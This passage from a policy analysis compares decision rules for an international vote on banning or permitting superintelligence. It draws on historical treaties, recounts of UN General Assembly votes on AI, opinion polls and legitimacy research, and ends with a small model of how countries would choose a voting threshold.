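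The American advantage was also temporary. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick deal on favourable terms, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its votes at 40%. MacAskill copies this by requiring permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But Intelsat's satellites gave no member power over the others. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first AGI project could grow into a world government, and recommends fixed voting power for each member country. If that is right, the initial voting shares could matter far more than Intelsat's did, and five years after AGI would be too late to change them.

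### Vetoes in earlier treaties

The founders of the United Nations accepted the Security Council veto in 1945 because the great powers would not join without it. Smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference, and the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter to show them that rejecting the veto would destroy the charter. Any permanent member can also block the veto's removal, since no amendment to the Charter takes effect until all five have ratified it.

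The veto has kept the great powers in the United Nations for eighty years, but it has also let them block action against themselves, as its objectors expected. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution that deplored its own invasion of Ukraine, although eleven of the fifteen Security Council members voted for it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in votes on peaceful settlement, and the Council has seldom applied the rule in recent decades. A council on superintelligence would need a broader version of this rule that its members couldn't ignore.

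The United States took the opposite approach to nuclear energy in 1946. Bernard Baruch, its representative, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. A country that broke the rules would have no veto over its punishment. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto and to ban nuclear weapons before setting up inspections. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

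The failure of the Baruch Plan is only partial evidence that a control agreement needs a veto. The Soviet Union also distrusted the plan because it would let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working, and because American allies had a majority in the body involved. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the voting rules were. Even some American officials thought Baruch's stand against the veto was unnecessary, because a serious violation would mean a confrontation between the great powers with or without one. The same problem applies to MIRI's drafts, since a vote to punish the United States or China would be effective only to the extent that other countries were willing to confront them.

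The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 lets any one of 44 countries block the ban, because the treaty can't enter into force until all of them have ratified it. Negotiators chose states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list covered every country thought able to build a bomb. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India.

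The nuclear test ban has had some effect even though it is not in force. In the quarter-century after 1998, only North Korea carried out nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors compliance. Similar compliance would offer little protection from superintelligence, where one violation might be enough to cause disaster. Requiring every country on a list to ratify also rewards the most reluctant one, which can keep building while the others wait. A safer treaty would take effect among the countries that had ratified it and leave them free to put pressure on the rest, though it would still fail if the United States or China stayed out for long.

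The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining under the high seas, gives vetoes to groups instead of single countries. Its council has 36 members. Four are large consumers of the minerals, four are leading investors in seabed mining, and four are major exporters of the same minerals from land. Each group forms a chamber, and the developing countries elected to the other seats form a fourth. When consensus fails, most decisions on important matters need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block them. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support (own calculation).

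If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining application, the application passes unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it. Two members of a four-member chamber can therefore prevent its rejection (own calculation). In a superintelligence treaty, the same rule would let two AI-developing countries secure approval for a project that all the others opposed, provided the experts had recommended it. If the treaty instead required these majorities for approval, the chambers would make approval difficult.

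Governments rewrote the seabed rules in 1994, largely to meet American objections, and reserved a seat for the United States on the council of the International Seabed Authority. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it, so the country can't take the seat. In April 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, without the Authority's approval.

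## How the result changes when the same votes are counted differently

The UN General Assembly has never voted on whether anyone may build superintelligence, but it has voted on other questions about AI. Counting those votes under different rules shows how often the result would have changed. Four recent votes concerned a Russian draft on AI governance, a scientific panel, AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and military AI in general.

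None of the four votes was about superintelligence, and none banned or permitted any technology. Governments gave up little by voting yes, so a yes is very weak evidence of how the same government would vote on a ban. The votes are useful only as real examples of how the world's states divide.

### The four votes

The closest vote was in November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved the Russian draft by 79 to 57. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report, says the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and excludes military uses. According to EconoTimes, Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain complained that the text lacked consensus. So not every no vote was an objection to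 what the draft said about AI. The full Assembly is due to vote on it in December.

The full Assembly took the other three votes. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the UN press record, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert Russia had nominated.

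On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons (UN library record, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). At the same meeting it voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for informal talks in Geneva on military AI (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

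The UN's press records list every state that voted no in the last three votes, but not those that voted yes or stayed away. Less is public about the November vote, since news reports name only some of the voters. The official list may not appear until December, as the UN General Assembly's roll calls for the Second Committee's 2025 session are dated 9 December. The population figures below are therefore mostly upper or lower limits.

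Official roll calls can also differ from what governments intended. After one vote in 2025, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia told the Second Committee that they had meant to vote yes. The text had only two opponents, so this did not change the result, but three votes could decide a close verdict on superintelligence.

### The same votes under six rules

The table counts only votes for or against, as the Assembly does. In the population count, each government's vote is weighted by its country's population. The double majority uses the EU's thresholds of 55% of states and 65% of population. In the last column, a simple majority of states decides, but the United States or China can block a proposal by voting no, though not by abstaining. We calculated all results using the UN's population estimates for 2023.

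| Vote | Simple majority of states | Two-thirds of states | Population majority | Double majority | Unanimity | US and Chinese veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian draft, 79–57 | Passes (58%) | Fails | Passes | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| Scientific panel, 117–2 | Passes (98%) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Nuclear command, 118–9 | Passes (93%) | Passes | Almost certainly passes | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
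| Military AI, 167–5 | Passes (97%) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A two-thirds threshold changes only the result of the Russian draft. With 57 votes against, the draft would have needed 114 in favour, 35 more than the 79 it got. It would also have passed if 18 of its opponents had abstained, because 79 votes to 39 is just over a two-thirds majority. Persuading a reluctant government to abstain is usually easier than winning its vote, so sponsors facing a two-thirds rule would probably seek abstentions first.

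Weighting votes by population would have helped the Russian draft. TASS, the Russian state news agency, lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among its supporters, and EconoTimes adds Mexico. Russia and its four co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea) presumably voted for it as well. These twelve states have about 45% of the world's people. If all 27 EU members voted no, as Ireland's objection on the EU's behalf suggests, there are 36 known opponents, which together have 13% of the world's people. Even if the other 21 opponents were the most populous countries left, the noes would represent less than 40% of humanity (own calculations).

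That result depends almost entirely on India and China. The other ten known supporters have 9% of the world's people, a smaller share than the 36 opponents have. The draft would also have passed under the EU's double-majority rule unless the unnamed opponents together had over 900 million people, about as many as Bangladesh, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan combined.

The population result for nuclear command is less certain because nobody has published a full list of supporters with the press record. The nine opponents (Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have 9% of the world's population. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. The remaining countries have 52%. The 118 supporters needed just over 9% for a population majority and about 17%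 for the double majority (own calculations). They would have fallen short only if most of the large countries among the remaining ones had abstained or been absent.

An American veto would have stopped all four proposals, while a Chinese veto would have stopped none. China supported the Russian draft and, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, the scientific panel. It abstained on nuclear command. It almost certainly voted yes on military AI, since it neither opposed the proposal nor abstained, and it took part in other votes at the same meeting. An arrangement that required both countries' consent, like MIRI's November agreement, would have rejected all four proposals.

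### When abstentions and absences count

Support looks higher in the first table for proposals on which many states abstained or were absent. The next table measures the same votes against all 193 members and the whole world population, so abstentions and absences count as noes (own calculations).

| Vote | Majority of all states (97) | Two-thirds of all states (129) | Majority of humanity | Double majority (107 states, 65% of humanity) |
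|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian draft, 79 yes | Fails | Fails | Unclear (at least 45%) | Fails |
| Scientific panel, 117 yes | Passes | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nuclear command, 118 yes | Passes | Fails | Almost certainly fails (at most 51%) | Fails |
| Military AI, 167 yes | Passes | Passes | Passes (at least 65%) | Almost certainly passes |

Only the vote on military AI does equally well in both tables. The vote on the scientific panel had two opponents, but 72 states were absent, so it would have fallen 12 votes short of two-thirds of all members. That vote was a routine appointment, which attracts fewer delegates than a decision on superintelligence would, so its attendance doesn't predict turnout for such a decision. But the absences show that a rule based on full membership needs a way to get more governments to vote, such as holding the vote over several days or accepting votes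 cast from capitals.

The resolution on nuclear command passed by 118 votes to 9, but China, India and Pakistan, which abstained, account for 38% of humanity. Adding the nine opponents brings that share to 47%. The supporters could have represented a majority of the world's people only if nearly all of the other 41 abstainers and the 22 absent states had tiny populations. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. A superintelligence ban adopted in the same way would have wide support among states, but none from the AI powers.

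The disagreement over the number of November abstentions doesn't affect either table. EconoTimes reports 47, which matches its count for a vote on trade, so the figure could be a copying mistake. But 47 abstentions would bring the number of states voting to 183, the same number as voted on sand and dust storms at that session (own calculation). The official roll call should show which count is correct.

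### Changes of position and changes of rule

All four proposals fail under unanimity, but two earlier AI texts passed by consensus. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* without a vote. It also set up the scientific panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the UN. Less than six months later, the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel's members and opposed them. Under a consensus rule, the panel would therefore have been created in 2025 but left without members in 2026.

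In UN votes on military AI, one large country, the United States, changed its position within a year. In November 2024 the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a text by 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* does not list the United States among the opponents or the abstainers. A year later the committee approved the next text by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against it.

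The yes share fell slightly, from 98.8% to 97.1% of the votes cast. The opposing countries' share of the world's population rose from 2% to about 7%, mainly because of the United States, but this was still far too little to block the text if votes were weighted by population. An American veto is the only rule in the first table that would have changed the outcome from one year to the next (own calculations). The two texts were not identical, so the wording, as well as a new government, may have contributed to the American change.

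A recount also assumes that governments would have voted the same way under any rule, which is doubtful. If the United States had held a veto, the sponsors of all four texts would have negotiated with it first, and might have ended up with weaker texts that passed. If votes had been weighted by population, Russia would have lobbied Indonesia and Pakistan and ignored most small islands. Some of the 42 or 47 states that abstained in November might have taken a side if an abstention had counted as a no. So the tables show the result each rule gives for a fixed set of votes, not what the Assembly would have decided if it had always used that rule.

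### A vote by citizens

Opinion polls are the only guide to how a worldwide referendum might go. But no published poll appears to have asked people in India, China and a broad range of other countries the same question about allowing superintelligence. Any estimate therefore has to be based on answers to other questions or answers from other countries.

The Future of Life Institute asked the closest question in its American poll, where 64% agreed with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The United States has 4% of the world's people. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, including India but not China, and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

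Pew's answers don't translate directly into votes, because someone can be excited about AI in daily life and still want to keep superintelligence illegal. The survey is also compatible with a large victory for either side, depending on how the large middle group votes. If that group abstained, 68% of the remaining voters would be on the concerned side. The concerned side would have 37% if the middle group voted with the excited group, and 83% if it voted with the concerned group (own calculations, treating the medians as if they came from one country).

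Even within a single country, the result depends on the question asked. Half of the Americans in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited, 14 percentage points below the share who agreed with the Statement. The Statement names a specific technology and sets conditions for allowing it, while Pew asked about a general feeling.

Governments also react to wording. In 2025 the First Committee voted separately on many paragraphs of a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament. According to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), one paragraph got 153 yes votes and another got only 94, with 58 abstentions. The whole text got 145. A ballot on whether to "permit safe superintelligence" and one on whether to "end the prohibition" could produce a similar gap, even if both had the same legal effect.

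How India and China vote could matter more than all of this. The table shows how many Indians and Chinese would have to support the ban for it to survive if everyone on earth voted and the share in the first column applied in every other country (own calculations).

| Support for the ban in the rest of the world | Needed in India and China if a simple majority can lift the ban | Needed in India and China if lifting takes two-thirds |
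|---|---|---|
| 64% (Americans who agreed with the Statement) | 25% | None |
| 50% (Americans more concerned than excited) | 50% | 3% |
| 34% (Pew's median for "more concerned") | 79% | 32% |

Under a simple majority, the support needed in India and China doubles from 25% to 50% between the first two rows, even though both rows come from the same country and differ mainly in the question. A two-thirds threshold makes the result much less sensitive. In the first row, the ban would stay in place even if everyone in India and China voted to lift it.

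Little is known about what people in those two countries think of superintelligence. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. That suggests the Chinese public is friendlier to AI, but a person may like a translation app and still fear a system that no one can control. Ipsos warns that its samples in China and India are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Pew interviewed a broader sample of Indians but asked a different question. Some Chinese respondents may hesitate to contradict official policy in a survey, and they might hesitate even in a secret ballot.

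The countries that nobody sampled affect the result even more than India does. Pew's 25 countries have about 44% of the world's people, or 26% without India. If a new poll found that 60% of the public in those 25 countries wanted to keep the ban, worldwide support could still be anywhere from 26% to 82%, depending on everyone else (own calculations). Opinion in the other countries is unlikely to be unanimous either way, but the range can't be soundly narrowed without polling people there. The surveys above are also more than a year old, and people may have changed their minds since.

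The available polls can't predict the result of a simple-majority referendum. They give slightly more support to the view that a proposal to lift a ban would fail if it needed a two-thirds majority, since only one-third of voters would have to oppose it. A useful poll would ask representative samples in India, China and the ten or so next largest countries the same yes-or-no question, then repeat it with different wording.

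### One set of positions under every rule

The four UN votes leave many governments' positions unknown, so a test of the rules has to use invented positions, which are not a forecast. Suppose a ban on superintelligence is in force and all 193 governments vote on lifting it. The 107 yes votes come from the 54 states in Africa, the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, the 8 in South Asia (including Afghanistan), the 11 in Southeast Asia, and the United States. The other 86 states vote no, including China, Russia, Japan and all of Europe. Supporters make up 55% of states and 64% of the population, close enough to several thresholds that one country could change the result.

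The next two columns each change a single vote. In the first, India votes no instead of yes. In the second, India still votes yes and China changes its vote to yes. Under square-root weights, the proposal needs 55% of the total weight. Averaged weights give each state the mean of its share of states and its share of population. The veto rule again requires a simple majority of states and gives the United States and China a veto each (own calculations).

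| Rule | Original positions | India switches to no | China switches to yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of states | Lifted (107 votes) | Lifted (106) | Lifted (108) |
| Two-thirds of states | Ban stays | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| Majority of population | Lifted (64%) | Ban stays (46%) | Lifted (81%) |
| Two-thirds of population | Ban stays | Ban stays | Lifted |
| Square-root weights, 55% needed | Lifted (62%) | Lifted (57%) | Lifted (67%) |
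| Averaged weights, simple majority | Lifted (60%) | Lifted (50.3%) | Lifted (69%) |
| Double majority (55% of states, 65% of population) | Ban stays | Ban stays | Lifted |
| Unanimity | Ban stays | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| US and Chinese veto | Ban stays | Ban stays | Lifted |

Five rules produce the same result in all three columns: both counts of states, square-root weights, averaged weights and unanimity. The margin under averaged weights is narrow, because losing almost any other large country after India would keep the ban. The result under each of the other four rules changes once. It changes under the population majority when India switches, and under the two-thirds population rule, the double majority and the veto when China does.

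China's vote matters under both the double majority and the veto rule, but for different reasons. Under the double majority, the original supporters have enough states but are about 1.4 percentage points short on population. One new supporter with more than 110 million people would close that gap, and China, Russia and Japan are the only states on the other side that large. Several medium-sized countries together could also close it, whereas under the veto rule no other state's support can replace China's.

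When each state has one vote, the result is stable if one large country changes sides, but not if several small ones do. In the original positions, the ban stays if 11 supporters switch to no, because the remaining 96 yes votes are one short of a majority. The 11 least populous supporters, among them Dominica, Grenada and the Seychelles, have about 2 million people in total. Together they could reverse the result, while India, with 1.44 billion people, could not do so alone (own calculations). Under a population majority, the same 11 switches would lower the yes share by less than 0.03 percentage points.

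A rule can also be stable because it almost never lets anything pass. Under unanimity, the ban stays in every column, and it would stay even with 192 yes votes. Under the two-thirds-of-states rule, the proposal is 22 votes short of the 129 it needs, so no single government could change the result by switching. If the proposal had started with 128 votes, one more yes from any government, whatever its size, would have changed the result, and this rule would have been the most sensitive in the table to a single switch.

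With the same positions, the result also depends on which side has to propose a change. If superintelligence were legal and the 86 opponents proposed a ban, they would lose under a simple majority of states, by 86 to 107, and under a population majority, with 36% of the population. If India switched sides, they would have 54% of the population, enough to impose a ban under a population majority but under none of the other rules in the table. If a change required two-thirds of states, neither side could change the law in any of the three cases.

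## Which rules governments and the public accept as fair

Governments can work out in advance whom a counting rule would favour. China would have 17.6% of the votes on superintelligence if votes were weighted by population and 0.5% if each state had one vote, so its diplomats have a reason to call population weighting fairer. Such claims about fairness deserve some suspicion, but they matter because a ban works only if the countries that could break it comply.

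Surveys can measure whether people think a rule is fair, but whether it is fair has to be argued. One vote per state treats states equally and people very unequally, counting by population does the opposite, and no survey can settle which kind of equality is more important. Beliefs about fairness also don't determine whether governments comply. The losing side may disobey a decision even though it thinks the rule was fair, or obey one it resents because it fears the consequences of disobeying. Many governments have complained for decades about the veto in the Security Council and still carry out the sanctions the Council imposes.

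### What surveys of the public have found

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an experiment on what makes people trust an international organisation. About 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States took part in late 2016. There were three rounds, on the UN and military conflicts, the UN and climate change, and the IMF. In each round, most respondents read one favourable sentence about the organisation and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading anything. The table shows how far each sentence raised the average rating above the control group's, with the three rounds combined.

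| What respondents read about the organisation | Rise in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in the countries affected | 0.53 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 |
| It meets in public | 0.43 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 |

All six effects are statistically significant, but the sentence about an equal say, which is the closest to a voting rule, had the smallest effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.46 (own calculation from the published t-value), so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as that of a prompt response. Some respondents may not have believed the sentence, since five countries have vetoes in the Security Council and the IMF gives large economies more votes. Dellmuth and colleagues also think that reading one positive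 sentence has less effect than experiencing how an organisation actually works. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people care little about equal votes, though it is better evidence that they also care about several other things.

In a vote on superintelligence, requiring two approvals several years apart would make the assembly look slow. A secret ballot would protect governments from pressure but make the assembly look less open.

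*Communication about Authority and Purpose* reports a later experiment in which respondents weighed several features of an organisation at once. Information about its procedures and performance affected their confidence more than information about its power or purpose. The organisation's purpose could raise or lower confidence, depending on people's politics and country. If the same is true of superintelligence, some people would distrust an assembly set up to control it, regardless of how its votes were counted.

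Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera studied voting rules more directly in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*. In 2019 they surveyed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between hypothetical versions of the UN that differed in nine respects, including who had a veto, how countries shared the votes and how large a majority a decision needed. With enough of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support, even if respondents can't explain their reasons.

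Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* reports that making decisions binding only on the members that accept them was the least popular option in every country. Ordinary treaties work this way, including the one Miotti proposes. Respondents preferred decisions that bind everyone, on important economic and environmental matters as well as security. They also liked the idea of a second chamber of directly elected representatives, which would bring a vote on superintelligence closer to a vote by citizens.

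Opinions on the veto were more self-interested. Ghassim's article in The Conversation, *Calls by Zelensky and Biden for UN reform are supported by people*, reports that Chinese, Russian and American respondents on average wanted their governments to keep the veto, while Argentines, Indians and Spaniards were significantly less keen. Yet both groups favoured giving vetoes to more of the important countries, which would let even more governments block decisions. Perhaps they saw a veto as a mark of status, or hoped their own country would get one. Ghassim and colleagues found more generally that people's preferences depended on whether a reform would increase or reduce their country's influence.

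Other research, however, suggests that vetoes reduce legitimacy. Dellmuth and colleagues cite a study by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. The findings are compatible if people mainly dislike other countries' privileges.

Public support for strong global institutions can be high. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* summarises a survey by Ghassim and Pauli in which majorities supported a democratic world government limited to global issues. Support averaged 75% in partly free and unfree countries and was lower in free ones, possibly because their citizens fear losing democratic rights. If so, countries with elected governments may be the hardest to persuade, even though those governments' consent would be the best evidence of what their people want.

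No respondent in these experiments was asked who should decide about AI. The 2019 survey of UN designs included no African country and drew its respondents from people who had signed up for online surveys. People can also support binding UN decisions in a questionnaire without facing any consequences. An American who does so may reconsider when a binding decision closes an American laboratory while a Chinese one remains under suspicion.

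### What governments say about who may govern AI

At the UN's vote on its scientific panel in February 2026, the United States objected to the forum as well as the list of experts. According to the UN record, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. AP quotes her as saying that her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

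No change to the voting weights would answer this objection. A government that denies the UN's competence to appoint forty experts would hardly let it decide whether American companies may build superintelligence. The representative did offer support for "like-minded nations working together", which sounds more like MacAskill's project, with its American majority, than like a vote of 193 states. (That comparison is an inference; she mentioned no such project.)

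Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked for international frameworks that guarantee those countries "fair inclusion". Iran wanted developing countries' voices to be heard, and China wanted the panel to reflect the needs of different regions and stages of development. None of these statements specified a voting rule. Fair inclusion could mean anything from a chance to speak to an equal vote. The difference is large because the bloc has more than 130 members, who with equal votes could reach two-thirds of the General Assembly if they all agreed.

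Uruguay and Mexico also regretted that the United States had asked for a vote, although the panel had overwhelming support. Many diplomats evidently regard a recorded vote as a failure even when their side wins. Gould (2016) describes an abrupt increase in consensus decision-making in international organisations since 1990, and finds that over 40% of those she sampled used it as of 2012. This shows that governments are willing to work by consensus, but much of that work is routine, and a government that accepts consensus on a budget may not accept it on superintelligence.

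Britain's representative said that the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence and rigour, and he asked its members to publish their procedures, including how they would handle disagreements. A panel that certified superintelligence as safe would need published procedures far more, because a government that disliked the verdict would look for evidence that dissent had been suppressed.

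China, unlike the United States, called for close international cooperation on AI at the Security Council in September 2026. This does not show that China would accept a binding majority vote, especially since it has a veto in the Council.

Developing countries have defended equal votes at the UN since decolonisation gave them a majority there in the 1960s. Rich countries have usually replied that votes should reflect contributions. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) gives the example of Japan, which paid 1,600 times as much as Bangladesh into the regular budget but had the same number of votes. In 1985 the US Congress decided to hold back part of the American contribution until the UN weighted budget votes by what each member paid. The General Assembly kept equal votes, but in 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget before any vote, which gave large contributors a way to resist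 spending they disliked.

One explanation for that outcome is that votes also symbolize rank. *Reconciling Power and Equality* argues that a voting method symbolizes the group's social order, and that the right symbolism makes a decision easier to accept for the people who must carry it out. A small state may tolerate much informal pressure from a large one but refuse a written rule that gives it less voting power.

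The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, dealt with the dispute differently in 1994. If its council can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and 60% of the contributions. This lets donors and recipients block each other. Such a compromise is easier in a fund, because donors can stop paying and recipients can't get the money without them. Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* lists weighted voting at the UN among the reforms that go well beyond what members would agree to today.

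### Whether the losing side complies

The EU has a voting rule that every member has ratified and a court that can fine members who disobey. Even so, some members refused to carry out its September 2015 decision to divide 120,000 asylum seekers among them. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the decision. Hungary and Slovakia sued and lost, and Hungary still took nobody. Romania accepted several hundred people. Poland had voted in favour, but it elected a new government a few weeks later and then took nobody either. By the time the court ruled in 2020 that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had broken the law, the scheme had expired.

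A fair procedure may still help. *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) reports an experiment with 978 officials from 35 international organisations. The officials read a description of an invented organisation and judged how far its members would comply with its rules. The descriptions varied at random in whether a few powerful states dominated the decisions or all members could take part, and in whether the organisation could punish violators with economic sanctions or only by naming and shaming them.

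On a scale from −2 to 2, officials rated expected compliance 0.145 points higher if all members could take part and 0.170 points higher if there were economic sanctions. The first effect is equivalent to 7 in every 100 officials changing their answer from "barely comply" to "comply" (own calculation). Inspections and outside experts had no clear effect. Officials of security organisations were the most pessimistic, with 45% expecting states to comply barely or not at all.

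These results are expectations rather than records of what states did, and only 8.4% of the officials invited took part in the survey. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between the rules that negotiators would argue about, because all members can take part whether the rule is one vote per state, votes weighted by population, or consensus. The version in which a few states dominate is the closest to MIRI's November agreement, where the United States and China decide for everyone.

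Tokhi and colleagues take their explanation from social psychology. People who have a say feel partly responsible for the result, and equal treatment assures them that the group respects them. People who can't judge an outcome also treat a fair procedure as a sign that they can trust those in charge. This last effect could be strong among citizens, few of whom can assess a safety case for superintelligence. It is probably weaker in a foreign ministry with its own technical advisers and intelligence reports.

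Keeping a ban also depends more on the losers' compliance than lifting one does. If the assembly keeps a ban, the losers have to refrain from building something they want, perhaps for decades, and one capable country can defeat the ban by breaking it. If the assembly lifts a ban, the losers don't have to do anything. They are exposed to the risk whether or not they accept the decision, and could resist only by sanctions, sabotage or force. So the winners have a practical reason to care whether developers think a decision to keep the ban was fair, but much less reason to care whether countries without an AI industry think a decision to lift it was fair. Those countries would have to rely on the decision rule itself for protection.

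### Who would probably reject each rule

No government seems to have said which rule it would accept for a verdict on superintelligence. The judgements that follow are inferences from the statements above, each country's share of the votes, and what governments did under earlier treaties.

The United States would be the first to reject binding decisions by a majority of states. It would have one vote in 193 on an industry in which it leads, and it already objects to the influence of authoritarian governments. It would probably stay out and let its companies continue. China would find it awkward to reject equal votes in public, because it presents itself as an ally of the developing countries that benefit from them. It could instead join and run a secret project. India, with nearly 18% of humanity, could object that equal votes for states insult its citizens, though it has accepted them in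 the General Assembly.

Raising the threshold for lifting a ban would satisfy some of the governments that fear superintelligence but alienate those that hope to build it. Governments that hope to build it might still join, expecting to win a vote to lift the ban eventually, and then leave after enough defeats, as Japan left the whaling commission. A high threshold for imposing a ban would instead alienate the governments that fear superintelligence. Leaving would not protect them, so they would more likely form a smaller treaty and use trade to pressure developers.

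Hardly any government would call consensus unfair in principle. Complaints would come from the side that loses when no agreement is reached, and would probably start only after years of failed meetings. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have already been through those years and can threaten to negotiate elsewhere. If lifting a ban required consensus, a country that expected to build superintelligence safely would also find the rule unacceptable, since any rival could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

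Small states would reject population weights because these deny the equality of sovereign states. Most could do little except refuse to ratify, but a refusal would matter if the state hosted a large data centre. The United States and many European democracies would object because China's unelected government would cast about four times as many votes as the American one, and because India and China together could block any two-thirds decision. A democracy that considered this illegitimate might build superintelligence in defiance of the result and say it was defending its citizens' rights.

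A double majority of states and population is harder to attack as unfair because it treats states equally in one count and people equally in the other. The Global Environment Facility shows that rich and poor countries can agree to a combined count. But a double majority gives the United States little protection, since one state with 4% of the world's people can't block either count alone. The American government would probably demand a third count or a veto.

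Negotiators would probably never agree on a formula for weighting votes by affected interest. Every government would have to let somebody else forecast how much its people had at stake, and each would expect its rivals to manipulate the result. Poor countries might favour a measure that counted lives and would certainly oppose one that counted money.

Special standing for AI-developing countries would offend the Group of 77, and one of its members might respond much as India did to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. India called this discriminatory, never joined, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An AI treaty that gave the United States and China permanent vetoes could provoke the same response from India or another country that expected to become a leading developer. However,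 most countries without nuclear weapons did join the 1968 treaty, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament. Access to safe AI tools might similarly persuade countries to accept special standing for AI developers.

A ban on superintelligence could not last long without the United States or China. It could survive the absence of many countries that have neither chips nor laboratories, although it would lose much of its claim to represent humanity. Negotiators who care most about enforcement will therefore try to satisfy the United States and China first, which is the choice other governments would be most likely to call unfair.

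### By what rule to choose the rule

Before an assembly can vote on superintelligence, somebody has to choose its decision rule, and that choice needs a decision rule too. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides a default for international conferences, which adopt a treaty's text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. But the conference that wrote the convention also needed a voting rule, and states can still refuse to ratify a text they dislike.

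Philosophers and economists have often tried to stop the regress by appealing to uncertainty. People who don't know whether they will be in the majority or the minority have a reason to choose a rule that treats both well. Buchanan and Tullock applied this argument to voting thresholds, and Weitzman wanted countries to settle his geoengineering rule before they knew which side they would be on.

A small example shows how the argument works and how it fails. Suppose five countries have banned superintelligence and must choose the voting threshold for lifting the ban. Two are keen on superintelligence, and each has a 90% chance of wanting the ban lifted when the vote comes. Three are wary, and each has a 20% chance. The countries decide independently, and each wants only to be on the winning side.

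With a threshold of four, a wary country gets its way if it wants the ban lifted (20%) and at least three of the others agree (29.9%), or if it wants the ban kept (80%) and fewer than four of the others vote to lift it (96.8%). Its chance of getting its way is therefore 0.2 × 0.299 + 0.8 × 0.968, or 83%. The table gives this chance for each threshold. The last column is for a country that is equally likely to turn out to be any of the five (own calculations).

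| Votes needed to lift the ban | Keen country gets its way | Wary country gets its way | Country that doesn't know its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 74% | 64% |
| 4 of 5 | 18% | 83% | 57% |
| 5 of 5 | 11% | 81% | 53% |

If no country knew which position it would hold, all five would choose a simple majority of three. Once they know, the three wary countries prefer to require four votes, while the two keen ones still prefer three. As a country becomes more certain how it will vote, its choice of rule becomes more like a vote on superintelligence itself.

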